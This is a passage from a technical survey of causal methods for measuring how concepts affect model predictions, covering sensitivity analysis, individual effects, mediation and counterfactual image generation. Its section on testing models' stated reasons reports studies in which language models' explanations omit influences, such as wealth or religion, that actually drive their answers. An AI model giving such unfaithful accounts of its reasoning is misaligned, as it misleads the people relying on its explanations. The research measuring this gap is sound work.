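To judge whether such a strength is plausible, they leave out variables they have and see how much difference it makes. In posts about two weight-loss drugs, they omitted word categories such as exercise and healing, one at a time, and also masked the drugs' names and the writers' weights. An omission as strong as any of these would still have left the lower bound above zero. However, the confidence interval included zero, so chance could still explain the estimate.

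*Calibrated sensitivity models* (2024) builds this comparison into the method by limiting hidden confounding to a multiple of the measured confounding. In the road example, the raw difference between photographs with and without cars is 0.70, and adjusting for bicycles reduces it to 0.10, so the measured confounding is 0.60. If the unlabelled concepts could confound as much as bicycles do, the range would be 0.10 ± 0.60, which is too wide to be useful. If they could confound a tenth as much, it would be 0.10 ± 0.06. The actual error of 0.05 is within that margin, but choosing a tenth requires some knowledge of streets. It may help to imagine a specific missing concept. *Sensitivity Analysis for the Average Treatment Effect under Discrete Unobserved Confounders* (2026) argues for modelling the hidden confounder explicitly because this makes the results easier to interpret, and an unlabelled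 yes/no concept is a natural candidate.

Edited pairs of inputs could serve as an experiment to check an adjusted estimate. If the edits are good and their estimate differs from the adjusted one by more than chance would explain, there must be hidden confounding. Agreement is less informative. *The Hardness of Validating Observational Studies with Experimental Data* (2025) proves that experimental data can provide a lower limit on the amount of hidden confounding but, without further assumptions, no useful upper limit. The theorem concerns effects that vary with the features of each case, where a large error might affect only a few unusual inputs. If only the average effect is needed, enough good edits would make the adjustment unnecessary.

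## Effects for single inputs and for subgroups

An applicant rejected by a model wants to know why it made that one prediction, and Abraham and colleagues consider this the central question in explaining a model. They measure a concept's effect on a single prediction with the individual causal concept effect (ICaCE), which corresponds to the transplant's effect on Zeus.

### The effect on one review

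Write u for the circumstances that led to an input x. For a restaurant review, these include who the diner is and how the evening went. To define the effect of changing a concept C from its actual value to c′:

1. Keep the circumstances u as they were.
2. Set C to c′.
3. Average the model's output over everything that u leaves open, such as the choice of words.
4. Subtract the output for the actual input.

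In symbols, with x′ for an input produced after the change:

ICaCE(x, c′) = E[f(x′) | do(C = c′, U = u)] − f(x)

Suppose a review praises the fish, and a classifier gives a probability of 0.80 that the review is positive. If the fish had been bad, the same diner might have called it dull, bad or inedible, with equal chances, and the classifier would have returned 0.50, 0.30 or 0.10. The average of these is 0.30, so the individual effect is 0.30 − 0.80 = −0.50.

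In practice nobody knows all the reviews the diner might have written. Researchers usually have one edited version, x̃, and calculate f(x̃) − f(x). Here that gives −0.30, −0.50 or −0.70, depending on which word the editor chose, with a standard deviation of 0.16. The edits in *CEBaB* change enough text to allow such variation. The distribution of the number of character changes, as a share of the longer text's length, has peaks at about 28% and 77%.

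Averaging over K independent edits divides the standard deviation by √K, so four edits would reduce it to 0.08. Gat and colleagues found that averaging over several generated or retrieved texts improved every method they tested. Averaging doesn't help if the editor always writes "inedible".

The individual effect also depends on how the original review happened to be worded. If the diner's praise would typically have scored 0.75 but this review scored 0.80, "changing" the fish from good to good would give an effect of 0.75 − 0.80 = −0.05. These chance differences cancel out over many reviews, but they stay in the individual effect unless u includes the wording.

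This problem doesn't arise in the *LIBERTy* data, where nothing is random and a single pair gives the exact effect. Toker and colleagues observe that when word choices are random, the language model often writes an entirely new story. They mention generating several texts and averaging as one alternative.

Gat and colleagues define the effect slightly differently, holding the text fixed instead of the circumstances in which it was written. The review "Great fish" could come from a diner with no complaints or from one who didn't bother to mention a rude waiter, and their definition averages the effect over both possibilities.

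### Effects that cancel

Abraham and colleagues distinguish three questions about a concept such as food quality:

| Question | Quantity |
|---|---|
| How would changing it affect the output, given the circumstances behind this review? | Individual effect (ICaCE) |
| How would changing it affect the output on average, across all circumstances? | Average effect (CaCE) |
| How large is the average effect, whatever its direction? | Absolute effect |

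The absolute effect sounds like protection against cancellation, but it takes absolute values only after averaging over inputs. Suppose a mention of evening classes raises a hiring model's score by 0.4 for recent graduates and lowers it by 0.4 for senior applicants, and each group makes up half of the pool. Then

CaCE = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 0

and the absolute effect is |0| = 0. The sensitivity measure of Toker and colleagues would give 0.4.

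Abraham and colleagues also define a score for explanations of absolute effects, though they don't use it in their evaluation, and it treats the two sides inconsistently. It takes absolute values of the explanation's answers before averaging them, but averages the true effects before taking the absolute value. An explanation that gave every applicant's effect correctly would therefore be off by 0.4.

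But when absolute values are averaged, noise no longer cancels. If a concept had no effect, but the difference for each edited pair included normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.16, the average absolute difference would be about 0.13. A useful comparison is the same average for edits that reword the text without changing the concept.

Figures in *Biases in the Blind Spot* make it possible to estimate how much cancels in a realistic audit. Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from 2025, judged two versions of each of 2,500 loan applications. It approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, a net gain of about 92 approvals. The test behind this result compares the number of changes in each direction, a and b, through

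z² = (a − b)² / (a + b)

The reported p-value of 9.15 × 10⁻⁷ corresponds to z = 4.9, so a + b is about 355. Roughly 224 decisions changed in favour of the minority-religion version and 131 changed against it. The changed decisions make up 14% of all decisions, almost four times the net effect. The model answered each version only once, so some of these changes may be random, and the 131 unfavourable changes aren't proof that religion counted against anyone.

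### Conditional effects

An analyst who suspects that a concept works differently for different inputs can average within groups. With W for the characteristic that defines the groups, the conditional concept effect is

E[f(x) | do(C = 1), W = w] − E[f(x) | do(C = 0), W = w]

In the hiring example, the conditional effect is 0.4 for graduates and −0.4 for senior applicants. Weighting the two by group size gives the average effect of zero. A conditional effect can show only differences between groups defined by the chosen characteristic. If the analyst had instead split the applicants by home town, and every town had the same mix of graduates and senior applicants, the effect would have been zero in every town.

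The concept must not affect W. For example, grouping applicants by education to study the effect of gender would fail in the *LIBERTy* job data, because changing an applicant's gender can change their education and so move them into another group.

*Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) applies conditional effects to features of a text. Here W is typically an embedding, a long list of numbers from a language model that captures the text's length, content and style. Conditioning on this much detail brings the estimate closer to an individual effect but makes overlap harder to achieve.

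The same framework assumes that treating one case doesn't affect the outcome of another. This holds for a classifier that scores each input separately. But when a model chooses between two job applicants, changing one applicant's gender can also change the other's chances, so the pair should count as a single input.

Estimates for small groups are noisy. If individual effects have a standard deviation of 0.4, the average over 25 of them has a standard error of 0.08. Someone who tests twenty groups for differences at the 5% level should expect about one false positive, even if the concept has the same average effect in all of them.

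### Interaction and curvature

Effects can differ because concepts interact, as when a car raises the "bicycle" score only in photographs with a bicycle. In a model that adds up contributions on the logit scale, an interaction is an extra term that counts only when both concepts are present:

logit = a + b·C + d·W + e·C·W

Adding C raises the logit by b when W = 0 and by b + e when W = 1.

The effects on the probability can differ even when e = 0, because the function that turns logits into probabilities is curved. The table shows these effects when a concept adds 1 to the logit of each of four inputs.

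| Logit before | Probability before | Probability after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.047 | 0.119 | 0.072 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.731 | 0.231 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.150 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.982 | 0.029 |

A small shift in the logit changes the probability by approximately the shift times p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5. So a concept can appear to matter eight times as much for inputs near p = 0.5 as for confidently classified ones, even though it shifts the logit equally in both. Conversely, equal changes in probability can hide a real interaction. For example, a shift of 1 from a logit of 0 and a shift of 1.38 from a logit of −2 both raise the probability by 0.23.

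Whether to measure the effect in probabilities or logits depends on the purpose of the analysis. An applicant is affected by the probability or the final decision, but an engineer studying how the model combines concepts may learn more from the logits.

Curvature can change only the size of an effect when there are two classes, but it can also change the direction when there are three or more. Suppose praise for the service adds 1 to the logit for four stars and 2 to the logit for five stars, and leaves three stars alone. For a review with logits of 2, 0 and −2 for three, four and five stars, the probability of four stars rises from 0.12 to 0.24. For a review with logits of −2, 0 and 0, it falls from 0.47 to 0.27, because the logit for five stars rises more. These changes partly cancel, so averaging over the two reviews would hide much of the change in the four-star probability.

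### Measuring errors in individual effects

To judge an explanation method, researchers compare the effect it gives for an input with a reference effect from an edited or simulated pair. Both are vectors with one entry per class, and Abraham and colleagues use three distances between them:

- The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between the vectors.
- The cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. It ignores their lengths.
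- The norm difference is the difference between their lengths. It ignores their directions.

With two classes, whatever one probability gains the other loses. Let the reference effect be (0.30, −0.30).

| Explanation's answer | L2 | Cosine distance | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.03, −0.03), a tenth of the effect | 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 |
| (0.60, −0.60), twice the effect | 0.42 | 0 | 0.42 |
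| (−0.30, 0.30), the wrong direction | 0.85 | 2 | 0 |

The cosine distance can't distinguish the two answers that get the direction right, and the norm difference gives a perfect score to the one that gets it wrong. L2 is sensitive to errors in both direction and size but doesn't show which has occurred. An answer of (0, 0) and the answer that doubles the effect both have an L2 distance of 0.42. L2 also favours cautious methods when most effects are small, because the distance is then usually small even for a method that always answers "no effect".

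Toker and colleagues average the three distances. This gives 0.25, 0.28 and 0.95 for the rows of the table, so a reversed effect receives a heavy penalty. The cosine distance penalizes a reversal just as heavily when the effects are so small that the reversal hardly matters. If the reference is (0.004, −0.004) and the answer is the reverse, the cosine distance is still 2, although the L2 distance is only 0.01.

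When the reference is noisy, even a correct explanation has some error. In the fish example, an explanation that gave the true individual effect of −0.50 would still have an average L2 error of 0.19 against single edited reviews, because the reference depends on which word the editor chooses. A method that gives every input the same answer can get the average effect right and still be wrong about individual inputs. For the evening classes, zero is the correct average effect, but its L2 error is 0.57 for every applicant.

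Some explanation methods return importance scores on an arbitrary scale, so the distance between their scores and the reference effects means little. Toker and colleagues evaluate these methods by order-faithfulness, which is the share of classes for which the explanation and the reference agree on which of two concept changes has the larger effect. If the true effects of food and service on a class are 0.30 and 0.10, scores of 0.03 and 0.01 do as well on this measure as the exact values.

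### Testing a model's stated reasons

Language models can explain their own answers, and individual effects provide a way to check those explanations. When GPT-3.5 chose between the two nursing applicants, its explanations often mentioned skills and age but never gender, even though swapping the genders reversed its preference. Matton and colleagues turn this kind of comparison into a score for each question:

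1. A second language model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in the question and writes versions with one concept removed or replaced.
2. The model under study answers each version 50 times. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answers before and after the edit, averaged over the edits to a concept, is that concept's effect.
3. GPT-4o reads the explanations for the original question and records how often they present each concept as an influence.
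4. The faithfulness score is the correlation, across the question's concepts, between the effects and these rates.

Estimates from 50 answers are very noisy. If an edit had no effect and three possible answers were all fairly common, two samples of 50 would still diverge by about 0.04 on average. Matton and colleagues therefore fit one statistical model to the whole dataset. In this model, each edit shifts the log-odds of the answers by amounts drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of zero. All concepts in a category, such as "identity" or "behaviour", share the same spread.

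If identity has large effects in most questions, the model assigns higher probability to large effects in the rest, but it doesn't favour either direction. A shared nonzero mean would have pulled opposite effects towards each other. The researchers also pool the correlations across questions, because most questions have fewer than ten concepts.

In one question, a rich man and a low-income man are helping at a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements while the rich man checks the oven. The question is who is "generally incompetent", and one option is "undetermined". The table gives each concept's effect, then how often the explanations cite it.

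| Concept | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the men were doing | 0.37, 100% | 0.03, 100% | 0.03, 55% |
| What they had signed up for | 0.04, 2% | 0.03, 0% | 0.03, 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.28, 2% | 0.64, 0% | 0.03, 10% |
| *Faithfulness score* | *0.72* | *−0.34* | *0.45* |

GPT-4o's answers depended mainly on wealth, which its explanations never cited. The correlation calculated from its column alone is −0.50. Pooling moved the estimate towards the scores for other questions, to −0.34, and the 90% interval is still wide, from −0.92 to 0.28.

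The other two scores show the limits of using a correlation. GPT-3.5 scores 0.72 even though it almost never mentions a concept with an effect of 0.28. All three effects for Claude are 0.03, so its score depends on differences too small to appear in the table and on information from other questions, which is included through pooling.

A hidden influence is not always a prejudice. Both GPT models almost always answered "undetermined", and their explanations cited the ambiguity of the question. When the edit removed the men's wealth from the question, the models often chose the man asking for help, although the question was no less ambiguous. Matton and colleagues attribute this to safety training that makes models answer cautiously when a question mentions social identity. Swapping the men's wealth also showed a bias in an unexpected direction, with GPT-3.5 more than twice as likely to choose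 the man asking for help when he was rich.

The effect of identity varied widely between questions. For GPT-4o it reached 1.24 in a question about whether a Black man or a White woman was trying to buy drugs, but was 0.02 in a question where the text states who stayed in a car. One explanation is curvature, because an answer that is already nearly certain is hard to change.

The overall scores come from 30 questions about social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams, with 90% intervals in brackets:

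| Model | Social bias | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals overlap too much to rank the models with confidence. All three models scored 0.95 on the five social-bias questions that can be answered from their text.

Some low effects may come from edits that failed to hide a concept. One medical question describes a patient with anorexia who refuses meals and insists she is overweight. Deleting the word "anorexic" barely changed the models' answers, probably because the rest of the question still implied the diagnosis. Matton and colleagues also found errors in 6% of the edited social-bias questions they checked and 10% of the medical ones.

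These models date from 2024 or earlier, but later work has found similar gaps. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured 11 kinds of bias in five models. The correlation between bias in the models' written reasoning and bias in their answers was mostly below 0.6.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* tests seven models, most of them from 2025, on hiring, loans and university admissions. It flags a concept that shifts the decisions significantly but that the model cites as a reason in at most 30% of the responses where the decision changed. Loan applicants' religion was cited in 12.4% of those responses. In hiring, the flagged effects were between 2.7 and 5.1 percentage points. They favoured women and applicants with names associated with Black Americans, and one model, QwQ-32B, also favoured Spanish speakers. The models cited concepts as reasons more often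 than the flagged cases suggest. Across the three tasks, 83% of the unflagged combinations of model and concept in the tables were unflagged because the model cited the concept too often.

The divergence that Matton and colleagues use is positive for a change in either direction, so opposite changes don't cancel as they do in the net count in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. Their approach requires far more answers per question, so they tested only 30 questions about social bias, using 14,900 answers from each model.

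## Direct and indirect effects of one concept through another

When Matton and colleagues edit one concept in a question, they assume that concept can change without affecting the others. This is reasonable for the candidates' ages and genders, but less so for education and work experience in a CV. Someone who had done a doctorate would probably have had a different career. To measure how education affects a hiring model's score, we have to decide whether the work experience in the CV should change too.

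If a change in education should also change work experience, work experience is a mediator, and education affects the score by two routes. The CV mentions both the degree and the jobs it led to. Two such routes can have opposite effects. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first presented in 2001) uses the example of a contraceptive pill suspected of causing blood clots. Pregnancy also promotes clots, so the pill may cause some clots directly while preventing others by preventing pregnancies.

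### A worked example

Suppose a hiring model responds to a postgraduate degree (C) and long work experience (M). Half of the applicants have the degree. In this invented job market, 80% of people with the degree gain long experience, compared with 30% of people without it, and the degree is the only reason for the difference. The score for a CV is

f(C, M) = 0.1 + 0.2C + 0.4M + 0.1CM

M(1) is the experience an applicant would have with the degree, and M(0) is the experience they would have without it. We can separate the two routes by setting C to one value and experience to what it would be under the other. If everyone had the degree but only the experience they would have had without it, 70% would score 0.3 and 30% would score 0.8, for an average of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.45. The table gives all four averages.

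| | Experience as without the degree, M(0) | Experience as with the degree, M(1) |
|---|---|---|
| No degree in the CV | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| Degree in the CV | 0.45 | 0.70 |

The total effect lets both concepts change, so it runs from the top left of the table to the bottom right:

Total effect = E[f(1, M(1))] − E[f(0, M(0))] = 0.70 − 0.22 = 0.48

The natural direct effect changes the degree but leaves each applicant with the experience they would have had without it:

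Natural direct effect = E[f(1, M(0))] − E[f(0, M(0))] = 0.45 − 0.22 = 0.23

The natural indirect effect leaves the degree in the CV and changes only the experience:

Natural indirect effect = E[f(1, M(1))] − E[f(1, M(0))] = 0.70 − 0.45 = 0.25

The controlled direct effect gives every applicant the same experience, m:

Controlled direct effect = E[f(1, m)] − E[f(0, m)]

This is 0.2 if nobody has long experience and 0.3 if everybody does.

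The natural direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect, 0.23 + 0.25 = 0.48. But this split is not unique when the two concepts interact, as *Longitudinal Mediation Analysis Using Natural Effect Models* (2019) points out. If we instead change the experience first, while the CV still has no degree, the indirect effect is 0.42 − 0.22 = 0.20, and adding the degree then gives a direct effect of 0.70 − 0.42 = 0.28. The two splits differ by 0.05, which is the interaction of 0.1 multiplied by the 50-point rise in experience. Pearl's definition of the indirect effect holds the treatment at its starting value, so it would give 0.20. Published indirect effects can therefore differ simply because researchers held the concept at different values.

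According to *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018), Robins and Greenland first called the effects of 0.23 and 0.25 the "pure direct" and "total indirect" effects. Pearl later used the word "natural" to emphasize that the mediator still varies naturally from person to person. A natural direct effect can differ greatly from a controlled one. In one of Pearl's examples, a patient takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, and the drug works only with aspirin. The drug's natural direct effect on this patient is zero, because they take no aspirin without the drug, but its controlled direct effect is not zero if we give them aspirin both with and without the drug.

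### What each effect requires

To estimate these effects from a collection of CVs, we need assumptions about confounding on both routes. *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* (2016) lists the four that Pearl used for natural effects. Within groups alike on the adjustment set Z, they are:

1. The score that an applicant would get with a given degree and experience is unrelated to whether they have the degree.
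2. Among people with the same degree status, this score is also unrelated to their actual experience.
3. The experience that an applicant would have with or without the degree is unrelated to whether they have it.
4. The score that an applicant would get with the degree and a given amount of experience is unrelated to the experience they would have had without the degree.

The total effect can be estimated without measuring experience, provided that nothing outside Z confounds the degree and the score. *Testing High-Dimensional Mediation Effect with Arbitrary Exposure-Mediator Coefficients* (2023) states that the first two assumptions are enough for the controlled direct effect, while the average natural effects need all four. The second assumption would fail if ambitious people gained more experience and also wrote more polished CVs, and the model scored polished CVs higher. Part of the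 effect of polish would then look like an effect of experience.

If all four hold, the mediation formula gives each entry in the table of averages. Leaving out Z for simplicity, it is

E[f(c, M(c′))] = Σ_m E[f | C = c, M = m] · P(M = m | C = c′)

The first factor comes from people with degree status c and the second from people with degree status c′.

The fourth assumption compares two situations that can't both occur, since nobody both has and lacks the degree. Statisticians call it a cross-world assumption, and no ordinary experiment can test it. Without it, the data may provide only upper and lower bounds on the natural effects, as *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect* (2025) explains. Interventional effects avoid the problem. Instead of giving each applicant their own M(0), we draw an amount of experience at random from the distribution for people without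 the degree. With M̃(c) for such a random draw, the effects are

Interventional direct effect = E[f(1, M̃(0))] − E[f(0, M̃(0))]

Interventional indirect effect = E[f(1, M̃(1))] − E[f(1, M̃(0))]

In the example, the interventional effects are again 0.23 and 0.25, but they can differ from the natural effects when the cross-world assumption fails. Suppose that the 30% of applicants who would gain long experience even without the degree are unusually good at presenting themselves. For them, adding the degree to an experienced CV raises the score by 0.5, while the average across all applicants is still 0.3. Adding it to an inexperienced CV raises the score by 0.2 for everyone. The natural direct effect is then 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.29. The interventional direct effect is still 0.23, because experience is drawn at random, independently of how well the applicant presents themselves.

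Pearl notes that measuring the natural direct effect in an experiment would require testing the same people with and without the treatment, which is rarely feasible. Measuring it can be easy for a classifier. We take the CV of someone without the degree, add the degree, leave the experience as it is and run the model again. The experience in the original CV is M(0), so we don't need the cross-world assumption if the edit is good. The indirect effect is harder to measure, because we need to know how much experience this person would have gained with the degree, and we can't learn that by running the model.

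### What the 2019 equations hold fixed

Because Goyal and colleagues overwrite C only after drawing all the concepts, M already has its value and doesn't respond to the change. In the example, long experience appears in 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 55% of CVs, and it stays at 55% whether we set the degree to 1 or 0. The two averages are

E[f(x) | do(C = 1)] = 0.45 × 0.3 + 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.575

E[f(x) | do(C = 0)] = 0.45 × 0.1 + 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.32

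and the effect is 0.255, about half of the total effect of 0.48. It is an average of the controlled direct effects, 0.45 × 0.2 + 0.55 × 0.3, weighted by how common each level of experience is.

Goyal and colleagues do not model how the concepts are generated, so their equations give 0.255 regardless of why degrees and experience are correlated. If experience leads people to take a degree, or if both depend on family background, 0.255 is also the total effect of the degree, because changing the degree would not change anyone's experience. If the degree leads to experience, 0.255 is only a direct effect.

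The raw comparison behind the conditional expectation score has the opposite problem. Here it equals the total effect (0.70 − 0.22 = 0.48), but it was wrong for cars and bicycles because the cars did not cause the bicycles to be there.

### What edits, simulations and prompts measure

An editor who changes only the degree measures a direct effect, but its size depends on which CVs they edit. Adding the degree to CVs that lack it raises the score by 0.23, because those applicants have the experience of people without a degree. Removing it from CVs that have it lowers the score by 0.28. If we count both changes as the effect of adding the degree, the average over all applicants is 0.5 × 0.23 + 0.5 × 0.28 = 0.255. Editing only the degree across the whole population therefore gives the same result as the 2019 equations.

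The human edits of restaurant reviews in *CEBaB* are of this kind. Gat and colleagues draw a causal graph for these reviews in which the diner's opinions of the food, service, ambiance and noise do not influence one another. Under that graph, the direct and total effects are the same unless the star rating acts as a mediator. But if a rude waiter can lower a diner's opinion of the food, the edits miss that part of the effect of service.

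Toker and colleagues measure total effects in *LIBERTy*, because they recalculate every later concept before generating the new text. In their job data, the equation for work experience is

experience = 0.5 × age + 0.3 × education + noise

Suppose an applicant is aged 33 to 44 (code 1) and has a bachelor's degree (code 1). Her noise term for experience is 0.2, and all her other noise terms are average. Her experience is 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.0, which means 6 to 10 years. With a doctorate (code 3), it would be 1.6, which rounds to 2, or 11 to 25 years. Education also influences volunteering and certificates. The table compares changing education alone with changing it and letting the other concepts change as a result.

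| | Original | Only education changes | Later concepts respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Work experience | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Volunteering | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Certificates | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Quality before rounding | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Quality label | Potential hire | Potential hire | Recommended |

A model that had learned the quality equation perfectly would recommend this applicant only if the other concepts also changed in response to the doctorate. A doctorate has a total effect on her label but no direct effect.

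Gender affects quality only through mediators, so its average effect in the simulated world, 0.37 on the scale from 0 to 2, is entirely indirect. The corresponding figures for DeBERTa and GPT-4o, 0.43 and 0.21, are also total effects. To measure either model's response to gender itself, someone would have to regenerate the statements with gender changed and education and the other concepts held fixed, which the published equations make possible.

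When a language model does the editing, the prompt determines which effect the edits target. Gat and colleagues tell the model to keep the confounders fixed but not the mediators, which targets the total effect. They note that also keeping the mediators fixed would target the direct effect.

Toker and colleagues compared four prompts for editing job statements, judging them against total effects. The prompt to keep everything else unchanged had the largest average error, 0.59. The prompt to fix only the confounders had an error of 0.55. Fixing the confounders and also naming the mediators that might change gave 0.57, while listing all the concepts and saying that some might need adjusting gave 0.54. Toker and colleagues describe the prompt that names the mediators as the best, but in their results the prompt that lists all the concepts had the lowest error.

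The prompt that targets a direct effect did worst, as we would expect when the standard is a total effect. But the differences are small, and allowing a mediator to change is not enough to get the total effect right. The editing model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had to estimate how much each mediator would change without being given the equations.

Two estimators can therefore disagree even though both are correct. In the invented job market, an analyst who edits degrees into and out of CVs would report 0.255, while one who simulates whole careers would report 0.48. Collecting more CVs would not close this gap. On a benchmark based on total effects, the first analyst's estimate would be off by 0.225, even though the edits were perfect. To compare such results, readers need to know which concepts each analyst held fixed and at what values.

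Which effect to measure depends on how it will be used. For discrimination in hiring, Pearl quotes a 1996 US court ruling in which the question is what the employer would have done if the applicant's race or sex had been different and everything else the same. This corresponds to a direct effect. The indirect effect matters if a law prevents employers from learning an applicant's gender. Any remaining preference must then come through qualifications, provided that nothing else in the application reveals gender. Deleting gender from the CVs that a model reads is a similar policy. We would need the total effect to predict how the model's scores would change if more people took postgraduate degrees.

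### Splitting an effect inside a network

The same mathematics applies when the mediators are parts of a network rather than facts about an applicant. Rountree and colleagues treat the vectors that represent concepts inside a network as mediators and ask how much of an effect each one carries. With several mediators, the split is

total effect = direct effect + Σ_j (indirect effect through concept j) + residual

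For a treatment that goes from 0 to 1, with Y for the output and M₋ⱼ for all the mediators except Mⱼ, the indirect effect through concept j is

E[Y(1, Mⱼ(1), M₋ⱼ(0))] − E[Y(1, Mⱼ(0), M₋ⱼ(0))]

Only Mⱼ takes its new value, while the other mediators keep their old ones. The residual contains the effects that arise only when mediators change together. Suppose the output is 0.1M₁ + 0.1M₂ + 0.3M₁M₂, and the treatment switches both mediators from 0 to 1. The total effect is 0.5, but each mediator contributes only 0.1 when it changes alone, so the residual is 0.3. This split doesn't require knowing whether one mediator influences another.

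Rountree and colleagues build a wrapper around an existing network. They freeze the network and use its internal activations to produce one vector per concept. The vector's length shows whether the concept is present, and its direction can encode how the concept appears, such as how steep a climb is. A new final stage, h, calculates the output from these vectors alone. Because no path bypasses the vectors, the direct effect is zero by design.

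The wrapper first learns to predict the concept labels and to produce the desired output, Y. For the aircraft, Y is the original network's pitch and roll commands. Training then adds penalties for violating three conditions. M denotes all the concept vectors, 0 denotes the case where every vector is zero, and Δⱼ denotes the change in output when vector j alone is switched on from zero.

- Necessity: an absent concept should have no influence. For each absent concept, a second model generates a vector that the concept might have had if it were present. The penalty is the squared change in the output when this vector replaces the actual one.
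- Sufficiency: the present concepts should be enough to produce the right output. The penalty is |h(0) + Σ Δⱼ − Y|², where the sum covers only the present concepts.
- Independence: the separate contributions should add up. The penalty is |h(M) − h(0) − Σ Δⱼ|², where the sum covers all concepts.

An optional fourth penalty applies when a present concept contributes less than an equal share.

The necessity penalty conflicts with the causal concept effect, which measures how the output changes when an absent concept is switched on. Training with the penalty pushes that change towards zero. If a wrapper satisfied the necessity condition perfectly, its output would stay the same when someone inserted "climb" into a situation labelled "dive". That may be sensible for mutually exclusive manoeuvres, but it would be a strange requirement when adding a car to a street.

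To evaluate the wrapper, Rountree and colleagues calculate what share of the effect passes through concepts that are present. The last column of the table shows the share we would expect if the effect were equal for every concept.

| Task | Wrapper with penalties | Wrapper without penalties | Earlier design | Equal effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft control | 94.5% | 88.1% | 50.0% | 50% |
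| Driving | 89.8% | 87.5% | 33.1% | 33% |
| Bird species | not tested | 91.3% | 41.6% | about 6% |

The earlier design is another concept wrapper for the first two tasks and a concept bottleneck model for the birds. Most of the improvement comes from the new architecture. The penalties add about six percentage points for the aircraft and two for driving, and the 95% intervals with and without them overlap in both cases.

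The results also show that predicting a concept accurately is different from using it. On the aircraft task, the earlier wrapper identified the type of pursuit with 91% accuracy and distinguished climbing from diving with 98% accuracy, yet half of its effect passed through absent concepts. In a version of the new wrapper with a larger encoder, adding 10% noise to the concept labels reduced accuracy on the type of pursuit only from 96.4% to 96.2%, but reduced the share of the effect carried by present concepts from 97% to 72%.

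A high share doesn't mean each concept has the right effect. For an aircraft climbing in "lead pursuit", with its nose pointed ahead of the aircraft it follows, the researchers compare similar situations in which "climb" becomes "dive". They measure how far the vectors for "lead" and "lag" move the output, although neither label has changed. Movement through "lead" counts as an effect of a present concept, and movement through "lag" as an effect of an absent one. The score therefore shows whether absent concepts interfere, but not how strongly climbing itself affects the controls.

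In the bird test, the researchers switch off one attribute at a time. An average image has only about 7 of the 112 attributes, so small influences from the many absent ones can add up to a large share of the total.

Some failures are not visible in the averages. When the car is turning left or right, about a quarter of the effect still passes through "straight". More seriously, even with the penalties, the placebo concept carried 36% of the effect in the aircraft wrapper with the larger encoder and 35% in a version of the driving wrapper.

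Making the explanation clearer also makes the imitation less close. In the main driving test, each concept vector has one number, and the new wrapper's mean squared error in reproducing the driving commands is 0.042, compared with 0.0015 for the earlier design. Rountree and colleagues report that both could still complete the driving task. With 16 numbers per concept, the new wrapper's error falls to 0.003, but the share of the effect that passes through present concepts also falls, to 72%.

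All these effects hold only within the wrapper, which replaces the original network's final layers. If the driving network steers by shadows on the road, a wrapper with vectors only for "straight", "left" and "right" might still produce similar commands and attribute them to those three concepts. Measuring the effect of a bend or a shadow on the original network requires changing the road image and running that network on the changed image.

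## Estimating the effect by generating counterfactual inputs

Researchers can recolor a bar in an artificial image exactly, but they can't retake a street photograph with one car missing. Goyal and colleagues therefore train a generative model to produce images with and without a concept, then run the classifier on both. Because the model only approximates the generative process g, its inaccuracies can cause errors in the estimate.

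### Two estimators from one generator

The generator is a conditional variational autoencoder, which consists of two networks trained together. An encoder compresses an image into a list of numbers, the latent vector z, and a decoder turns z back into an image. Both networks also receive the concept value C and the true class L. Since the decoder gets these labels separately, z only needs to describe the rest of the image, such as the position and width of a bar.

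The first estimator, Dec-CaCE, uses only the decoder:

1. Draw a random z and choose a class.
2. Decode z twice, once with C = 1 and once with C = 0.
3. Run the classifier on both images and subtract the second output from the first.
4. Average the differences over many draws of z.

The second, EncDec-CaCE, starts from real images:

1. Encode an image together with its labels to get z.
2. Decode z with the concept flipped.
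3. Run the classifier on the real image and the generated one. Subtract the output for the image without the concept from the output for the image with it.
4. Average the differences over the images of interest.

EncDec-CaCE can explain a single prediction. For example, Goyal and colleagues trained a classifier to tell women from men on data where 95% of the women and 5% of the men wore glasses. The classifier gave one face with glasses a probability of 0.88 of being a woman. When the generator removed the glasses, the probability fell to 0.40, an effect of 0.48.

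The table compares both estimators with a reference effect. The splits for the bars and pasted objects are the same as before. For the faces, they are the percentages of women and men with blonde hair.

| Images | Split | Reference effect | Dec-CaCE | EncDec-CaCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 99/1 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Bars | 98/2 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Bars | 99/50 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
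| Pasted object | 99/1 | 0.694 | 0.651 | 0.345 |
| Pasted object | 95/5 | 0.604 | 0.543 | 0.262 |
| Pasted object | 99/50 | 0.328 | 0.310 | 0.291 |
| Faces | 99/1 | 0.523 | 0.585 | 0.513 |
| Faces | 98/2 | 0.448 | 0.537 | 0.440 |
| Faces | 99/50 | 0.176 | 0.209 | 0.174 |

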